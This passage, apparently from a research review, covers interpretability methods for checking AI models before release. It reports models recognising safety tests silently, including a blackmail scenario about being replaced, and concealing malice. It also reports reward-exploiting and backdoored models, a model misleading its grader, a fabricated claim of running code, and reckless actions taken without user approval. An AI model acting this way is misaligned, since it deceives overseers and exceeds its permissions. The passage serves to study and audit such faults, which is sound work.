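- Deleting a true claim usually harmed rebuilding more than deleting a false one, though this was too noisy to settle individual cases.

Deleting a false but related claim increased the reconstruction error more than deleting an unrelated one. This may help explain why training doesn't remove invented claims. Naming the wrong Korean chronicle still points the reconstructor towards Korean history, so it can lower the error almost as much as a true statement would.

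All these checks test claims about what the text contained, which anyone can verify by reading it. The more interesting claims are about what the model is planning or suspects, and nobody has measured how often the verbalizer invents those. Because the verbalizer is a full language model, it could also draw conclusions that the original model never reached. A probe is much less able to do this because it only multiplies and adds.

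An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation. The researchers therefore find it impractical to run one on every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens, although a probe can cover them all.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained verbalizers to answer specific questions about an activation. Rewording a question raised or lowered scores by up to ten percentage points. They consider an unprompted description stronger evidence than an answer, because a question such as "Does the model think the user is Russian?" already suggests an answer.

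### Predicting behaviour from a short list of concepts

Restricting the answering model's input is one way to make its answers easier to check. Huang, Choi and colleagues did this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025). Their encoder works like that of a TopK sparse autoencoder and keeps only the 16 strongest of 32,768 concepts for each token.

A matrix then turns these strengths into a vector for the decoder, which is a copy of Llama with a small trained addition. The decoder receives a question along with the vectors, but never the original activations. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't tailor its concepts to one answer. This setup resembles CoCoMix's compression layer, except that the concepts go to a separate model and the original is unchanged.

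The encoder and decoder first train together on web text. The researchers cut each passage into three pieces of 16 tokens. Llama reads the first two pieces, the encoder compresses its activations from the second, and the decoder has to predict the third:

loss = −(log P(s₁ | concepts) + log P(s₂ | s₁, concepts) + …)

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the tokens of the third piece. If the second piece ends with "whisk two eggs with a cup of", a concept for baking would help the decoder predict "flour". The target is the real continuation of the web page, which may differ from what Llama would have generated. Huang and colleagues also tried using Llama's own predictions as the target, and the results were slightly worse.

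They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about a user, such as whether the user is married. They tested it on gender and age, which they had left out of this training. With enough web text, the decoder did about as well using 16 concepts per token as LatentQA, an earlier method whose decoder reads whole activations.

The decoder sometimes needed more than the 16 strongest concepts. In one experiment, the researchers used three kinds of trick prompt to get Llama to give dangerous instructions, and asked the decoder "What is the assistant thinking about right now?" before Llama replied. When the prompt framed the request as a dream, the decoder recognised the harmful action 50% of the time, and every other method stayed below 30%. For another trick, bypassing the list of concepts at test time more than tripled the decoder's success rate.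 The information was in the activations, but the 16 concepts didn't carry it in a form the decoder could use. These rates are somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried three wordings of the question and kept the best one for each method and trick.

In another experiment, researchers asked Llama to name prime numbers such as the 9,973rd, which it couldn't do without help. They then put the answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked Llama whether it had used a shortcut, its answer tended to describe a made-up mathematical trick. The decoders' answers mentioned the hint much more often, and the best results again came from bypassing the concept list.

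This is good evidence that Llama's account of itself was unreliable, but weaker evidence that the decoder detected Llama using the hint. The decoder read activations from the user's message, which contained the words "top-secret shortcut", so it may only have detected that a hint was there. Researchers could test this by including a hint that Llama does not use and checking whether the decoder's answer changes.

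### Asking the model what it notices

Llama's invented trick shows the basic problem with self-reports. A model is trained on many descriptions of how people think, so it can produce a convincing account of its own thinking without examining its activations. To test whether a self-report reflects the activations, researchers need to know what the activations contain before they ask the model.

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this by adding a known concept to a Claude model's activations. To get a vector for bread, for instance, he recorded the model's activation just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average over many other words. He then told the model that he could inject thoughts into its activations, added the vector while it responded, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was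 about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported a thought before mentioning the concept and then identified it correctly. Without the first condition, the model could have inferred the concept from what it had already written.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models Lindsey tested never reported one. That is a good result, but it is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, which would be far too high for detecting rare events. Because most injections go unreported, a "no" from the model is weak evidence that there was no injection.

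Naming the concept isn't very surprising, since steering towards bread makes a model write about bread. What needs explaining is how the model notices an injection first. Lindsey tested several explanations that don't require introspection:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result in Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The vector makes any "yes" more likely | Inject it during unrelated questions whose answer is no | No more "yes" answers |
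| The model reports a thought so that it can go on to mention the word | Let it talk about any concept if it detects nothing | 18% detection, about the same as before |
| Any large disturbance has this effect | Inject random vectors | 9 detections in 100, and only at a much higher strength |

The third explanation remains partly plausible. Random vectors sometimes triggered a report, and concept vectors with their sign reversed did so about as often as the originals. The words the model then reported, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no pattern. A model might therefore detect something unusual without being able to identify it, and then guess what it is. Lindsey suggests that detection could come from a fairly simple check for activations that don't fit their context.

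The result also depends on the question. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%. But only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised the injection.

A model may also detect more than it reports. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model denied injections in its written answers, while its internal signals showed that it had detected them. Adding information about introspection to the prompt raised the model's sensitivity to injections from 0.3% to 39.9%. Injections also shifted the answers to unrelated control questions, but by less, so a general disturbance can explain only part of the effect.

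Huang and colleagues ran a similar test to compare Llama's self-reports with the output of a trained decoder. They injected concepts into Llama while it read the message "Hi." and asked both Llama and the decoder what Llama was thinking about. The decoder had never trained on steered activations, but it named the injected concept much more often than Llama did, so Llama's activations contained information that its self-reports left out.

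In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Derek Shiller reassessed a year of this research. He repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested how much he could explain without introspection. He also examined the relation between accurate reports and a model's tendency to deny having mental states. A model that has learned to say it has no thoughts may answer "no" whatever its activations contain. He concludes that the results are messy, and that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection and generally weaken the case for it.

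Shiller doesn't claim to have settled the question. The strongest candidates for introspection are models like Claude Opus, whose activations outsiders can't edit. Lindsey's controls also ruled out a simple bias towards "yes" in Opus 4.1. But if open models can produce similar results without introspection, it is up to the companies to show that their models are different. That seems fair, especially since Lindsey used only one or a few prompts per experiment.

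Even a model that detected every injected concept might not explain its own decisions accurately. An injected concept is a large, artificial disturbance, which a model could detect with a mechanism that flags anomalies. Such a mechanism would not flag the reasons for an ordinary answer, because they are part of the normal computation.

### Checking a reading against other evidence

Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence when their errors are unrelated. Suppose the health service runs a second detector, with the same error rates as the better probe, on the 1,071 messages flagged at the 1% threshold. If the two detectors' errors are unrelated, the second flags about 52 of the 72 emergencies and 10 of the 999 false alarms, so about 84% of the messages that both flag are real emergencies. But a second probe trained on the same examples as the first might repeat every false alarm and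 add nothing.

One example from Huang and colleagues is closer to the second case. When Llama refused dangerous requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that mentioned legal contexts. Huang and colleagues count this as independent support because a separate procedure wrote the descriptions. But the decoder bases its answers on those same concepts, so some agreement is expected. The description also covers full stops and references to future events, and a concept that broad might be active on many harmless prompts.

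Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that SAE features generally supported their NLA descriptions, but the descriptions tend to be more specific than the features. For example, a feature for Korean history can support a description's theme without confirming that the text names a particular king.

Readings should also predict what a model will do on new inputs. If Llama refuses because of legal liability, rewriting a request so that it is legal but just as harmful should make Llama refuse less often. The researchers should write down this prediction before running the model. They should also give the same inputs to another language model and ask it to predict the outcome from the text alone. If that model predicts equally well, reading the activations has added nothing. A high score at the earliest layers is a warning sign, as it was with the triage probe.

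The last check is to change what the reading describes. NLAs make this fairly easy, because a person can edit the description and let the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. The difference between them is a steering vector:

v = ĥ(edited description) − ĥ(original description)

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 with a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, so they edited it to mention a mouse instead, changed the rhymes and food to match, and added the resulting vector at that one position. The next line ended with "a ferocious mouse" instead of "a starving rabbit". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the other completions were odd. Because the edited description contained the word "mouse", the vector may simply have made that word more likely.

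A second edit avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of a single token in the prompt. The model gave odd numbers much more often with the resulting vector than with a random vector. The edit didn't include a particular answer, so the vector seems to have changed how the model represented the reward. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

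A simpler mistake that Llama often makes is to answer that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When Huang and colleagues asked their decoder what non-numerical concepts Llama was considering, it mentioned times and dates in about 30% of cases, and concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90%. In 2024, a separate group, Meng and colleagues, had already traced such errors to neurons that respond to dates, and found that suppressing those neurons corrected the answers.

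## Deciding how far inspection supports trust

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to judge whether it will do something harmful once people depend on it. Evidence from inside the model could help by revealing a problem nobody had noticed, explaining one already seen in the model's behaviour, or showing that the model has no problem of a certain kind.

Showing that a model has no problems is much harder than finding one or explaining known behaviour. A tool that misses most problems can still find one, and a single confirmed case is enough to show that a problem exists. An explanation has to fit the known behaviour better than rival explanations do, and investigators can often test it by checking the training data or changing the prompt. But to show that a model has no problems, a tool would have to catch nearly every problem, including kinds nobody has thought of, and its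 users would have to know that it does. They can measure how often it misses problems only on models whose hidden problems they already know, usually because researchers planted them.

### Russian answers and a rigged tool

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Spanish or Arabic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read natural language autoencoder (NLA) descriptions of the model's activations in these conversations. In one conversation, the descriptions repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was Russian. The user's message mentioned vodka, but the references to Russian began before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five conversations, each involving a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the coming answer well before the model used it, and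 almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language. They later found training data of this kind. The explanation is convincing because they found this data, and the NLA's role was to help them decide where to look. Retraining without those examples would show whether they were the whole cause.

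In another case, a user gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, which looks like a lie about the tool's output. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on its own answer. They referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. A separate analysis of SAE features also indicated that the early answer had outweighed the tool's.

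This matters for the repair because a model that relies too much on its own arithmetic needs different training from one that plans to deceive. Two methods found the early calculation, so the evidence for it is fairly good. The evidence that there was no plan to deceive is weaker, because it depends on the NLA not having missed one.

### Tests that Opus 4.6 recognised without saying so

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he is about to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 chose not to, and its output gave no sign that it suspected a test. But an NLA description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its behaviour is poor evidence of what it would do to a real engineer.

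Because nobody can directly observe what the model believed, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure behaved as a measure of test awareness should. For each transcript, they took descriptions at 50 random tokens of the model's responses and counted the transcript as "aware" if a grader model found a reference to a test in any of the descriptions. On 186 descriptions that two of the researchers graded by hand, the grader model's grades matched theirs 97% of the time.

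The share of aware transcripts was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, the share was 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding, 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% in real conversations on Claude.ai. The grader marked two of 50 sampled internal coding sessions as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

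The measure also changed as expected when the researchers intervened. Steering the model towards the idea of a test raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real use, the measure fell or stayed the same on all of them, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

This is good evidence that the descriptions track whether the model recognises tests. They don't show how often it does. One marked description in 50 is enough to count a transcript, so the result depends on how many tokens the researchers sample. If each description has the same small chance q of being marked, independently of the others:

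share of aware transcripts = 1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰

A share of 26% then corresponds to a q of only 0.6%, or about one description in 170. With 200 tokens instead of 50, the same q would give a share of 70%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

The NLA measure can also miss awareness that the model states in writing. On the blackmail test, the measure detected suspicion less often than the model wrote that it suspected a test. The descriptions didn't mention the suspicion even right beside the written remark. A low score therefore can't show that a model believed a test was real.

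A model's awareness that it is being tested also doesn't always matter. Some descriptions on SWE-bench Verified mentioned the benchmark by name, but a model can recognise a familiar kind of coding problem and still fix the bug the same way. Developers need to know whether recognising a test changes what the model does.

### Removing the idea of a test

One way to test whether a concept affects a model's behaviour is to remove it and see whether the behaviour changes. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the J-lens sometimes showed "fake" and "fictional" while a Claude model worked through a safety scenario. When the researchers removed the directions for such words, the model could show malicious behaviour it had otherwise concealed.

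This is stronger evidence than any description of the model's internal state, because the behaviour changed. It suggests that some of the good conduct in these scenarios depended on the model recognising them as artificial, and that a developer who treated that conduct as evidence of safety would have overestimated how safe the model was.

However, a model with part of its activations removed isn't the same as an intact model in a real situation. The result is more convincing if the model still behaves well when researchers remove unrelated words of similar strength, and if a more realistic version of the scenario produces the same misconduct without any edit. Misconduct is a reason to investigate, but its absence doesn't establish that the model is safe, because the model may represent the test in a way that the lens doesn't capture.

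The researchers also read the activations of two models that had learned to misbehave during training. In a model that exploited errors in the scoring of its answers, the lens showed "reward" and "bias". In one disposed to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". These words look like strong evidence to a reader who already knows what is wrong with each model. It is harder to say whether an investigator who didn't know would pick them out from thousands of other readings, which is what auditing games test.

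### Auditors looking for a planted motive

In an auditing game, researchers give a model a hidden fault and an auditor tries to find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. It had been trained on invented documents about a fake Oxford study of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 things that reward models supposedly prefer, such as chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why.

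The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Listing the model's odd habits wasn't enough to win. Its report had to establish that the model knew about these biases in reward models as a documented phenomenon. The results depended heavily on what else the auditor could search:

| Training data the auditor could search | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wins rose from under 3% to 12–15% | No reliable improvement |
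| All of it | More wins | No reliable improvement |
| Only the first stage, which included the fake study | No benefit | No reliable improvement |

In the last row, the auditor often searched for "reward model" and found the fake study almost at once. When all the data was available, it mostly searched the later stages of training and did worse. The percentages in the first row come from Anthropic, which calls the game a toy model of misalignment and treats the results cautiously.

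The first row is the most relevant to a real audit, because a real hidden motive may not come from any document that an auditor could search for. An NLA made success at least four times as likely there. But the auditor still failed in at least 85% of its attempts, and some features of the test helped it:

- The NLA started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had also read the fake study. A developer can do the same with its own model, but outsiders without the weights can't.
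- The researchers read a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for this motive. An NLA at a later layer mentioned individual biases but never reward models. An auditor with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.
- They changed the rules for grading reports after finding that an earlier grader gave too little credit to evidence from inside the model. The change seems reasonable, but it favours auditors with internal tools.

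The NLA also didn't help the auditor find significantly more odd habits. It mainly helped connect a habit the auditor had already noticed to its cause, so the game is better evidence that the NLA helps explain problems than that it helps discover them.

It also shows how little a clean result is worth. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden motive of this kind. An audit would detect it 15% of the time and never accuses an innocent model. If the audit finds nothing, the chance becomes:

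(0.10 × 0.85) / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) = 8.6%

Ten clean audits would bring it down to about 2%, but only if each had an independent chance of finding the motive. If all ten read the wrong layer, they could all miss it, and the developer would have learned almost nothing. These figures apply to a motive like the planted one, and the detection rate is unknown for kinds of fault that nobody has planted and tested.

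### What internal evidence adds to a release decision

Anthropic now routinely uses internal inspection before it releases a model. During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model was told not to use macros in a script, but it used one anyway and added a variable to indicate that it hadn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLA descriptions described the variable as a way to mislead the grader. Someone reading the script could see that the variable was false, but not whether this was a mistake or deliberate.

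By September, the procedure was largely automated. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, two versions of one model, a Claude-based investigator with an NLA looked for places where the model's activations seemed to differ from what it wrote. Claude grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups. In one group, the model left out a caveat that it apparently considered important. In another, it seemed to conclude that it was in a fake environment testing whether it would refuse, and then complied. In a third, it took a consequential action while representing the user as having approved it, though the user hadn't.

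In one chat, the model had no way to run code, yet it told the user about a new game strategy that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". The NLA's description at that point included "never actually ran it in the session". A careful reader could have spotted the fabrication from the transcript, but the description adds evidence that the model represented its claim as false, which makes an honest mistake less likely.

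Anthropic judged that these patterns were consistent with earlier models and that none indicated significant misalignment. That may be right, but the investigator read transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged, so this analysis could hardly have found problems that leave no outward trace. The activations also came from an early snapshot of the model. Since the investigator and the NLA are both Claude models, they could share blind spots with the model under study and with each other.

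Evidence that a model knows it is doing wrong hasn't by itself prevented a release. In its June card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals. Its interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

The overall ratings depend mostly on other evidence. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, not to internal readings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, kept the rating at "low".

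Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out the argument behind the rating. One claim is that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Four kinds of evidence support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how Anthropic trained these particular models, and the alignment assessment. Internal inspection is part of the alignment assessment, alongside many behavioural tests. Other claims concern whether safeguards would limit the harm if a model were misaligned. Anthropic lists among the limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This modest role for inspection seems about right, given how often the auditor failed in the auditing game.

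*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the newest card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, on this point. It reports that internal readings connected recognition of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the model's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, in direction or in size, so readers can't tell how much to discount the good results. The objection is fair, because the audit overstates the model's safety if recognising tests makes it more careful, and could understate it if recognition makes the model treat the situation as a game. Repeating the audit with the idea of a test removed would help to measure the effect.

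In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk from misalignment was still low, but he described marginal risk ratings as a matter of judgement: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe."

In 2025, OpenAI and Google relied more on what their models wrote and did. In its card for GPT-5, OpenAI described a monitor that searched the model's written reasoning for deception. Google's safety reports on Gemini described tests of whether the model could reason about its own situation and get around oversight. Written reasoning takes fewer resources to read in bulk than NLA descriptions, but it is also easier for a model to control. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

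Outsiders have to take most of this on trust. Without access to the weights, they can't rerun an NLA on a Claude model to see whether the published examples are typical. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but it evaluates how transparent and verifiable the cards are, not the models themselves.

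### How much weight to give it

The best argument for internal evidence is that it doesn't depend on the model's own account. Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural safety measures aren't robust to sophisticated failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because that serves some other goal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer an NLA to asking a model whether it thought it was in a test. When asked, the model may reread the conversation and draw conclusions it hadn't drawn at the time, and its answer is useful only if it is honest. An NLA instead takes a single activation and learns to describe it as completely as possible.

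The independence is only partial because NLAs can invent things, so confirming their descriptions by intervention is very important. The edit from "reward" to "penalty" changed Opus 4.6's answers, and that result doesn't depend on trusting the description.

The arguments for caution mostly concern what inspection misses. In 2025, Neel Nanda argued that interpretability will not reliably find deception in advanced models. Current tools leave part of a model's computation unexplained, and researchers can't tell whether that part contains something important. His argument counts against treating a clean inspection as a guarantee. He doubted that behavioural methods would be reliable enough either, and recommended using interpretability as one of several layers of defence.

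In the auditing game, for example, the SAE had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the concept that connected them, bias in reward models. NLAs may also miss information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model may be unable to put some information into words. For instance, a model with a hidden backdoor might not be able to describe the trigger, even though other methods can detect it.

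Sometimes a simpler tool also works better. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes built on SAE features were worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' messages when those messages were unlike the training examples, and the team cut back its SAE research. Arora and colleagues also note that supervised methods often outperform sparse dictionaries. These results are strong evidence against using SAEs as detectors when someone already knows what to look for and has labelled examples. They matter less for exploration, where no labels exist.

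Even when a feature is present, its label may be wrong, as with the "reasoning" features that responded to particular words rather than to reasoning. Training can also change internal readings without removing the behaviour they were supposed to reveal. Barez and colleagues list several risks of using interpretability for safety, including that partial or incorrect understanding can create false confidence.

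All these objections are serious obstacles to clearing a model. They matter much less when someone has found a problem and confirmed it in another way, because the tool's other misses don't make that problem less real. It therefore makes sense for a developer to delay a release over a confirmed internal finding but give little weight to a search that found nothing.

### Matching evidence to conclusions

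| Evidence | What it can support | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| A single NLA description or J-lens readout | A hypothesis worth checking | That the model was really planning or suspecting what the reading suggests |
| A probe with measured error rates on realistic new data | Sending a known kind of case to a person for review | That unflagged cases are safe, if the model's use has changed since the measurement |
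| A reading that rises and falls as a test becomes less or more realistic | That the reading tracks recognition of tests | How often the model recognises them, or whether this changes its behaviour |
| A reading that leads to matching training data | A likely cause of a behaviour people have already seen | That there is no other cause |
| An edit that changes behaviour as predicted, when random edits don't | That the edited representation influences behaviour in the situations tested | That it does so elsewhere, or that its name is complete |
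| Misconduct that appears when the idea of a test is removed | That earlier good results may have depended on recognising the test | How often the intact model would misbehave in real use |
| An auditor that finds a planted fault | That the tools can find faults of that kind | How often they would find faults nobody planted |
| A search that finds nothing, with a known detection rate | A reduction in the estimated chance of similar faults, often a small one | That the model has no hidden faults |
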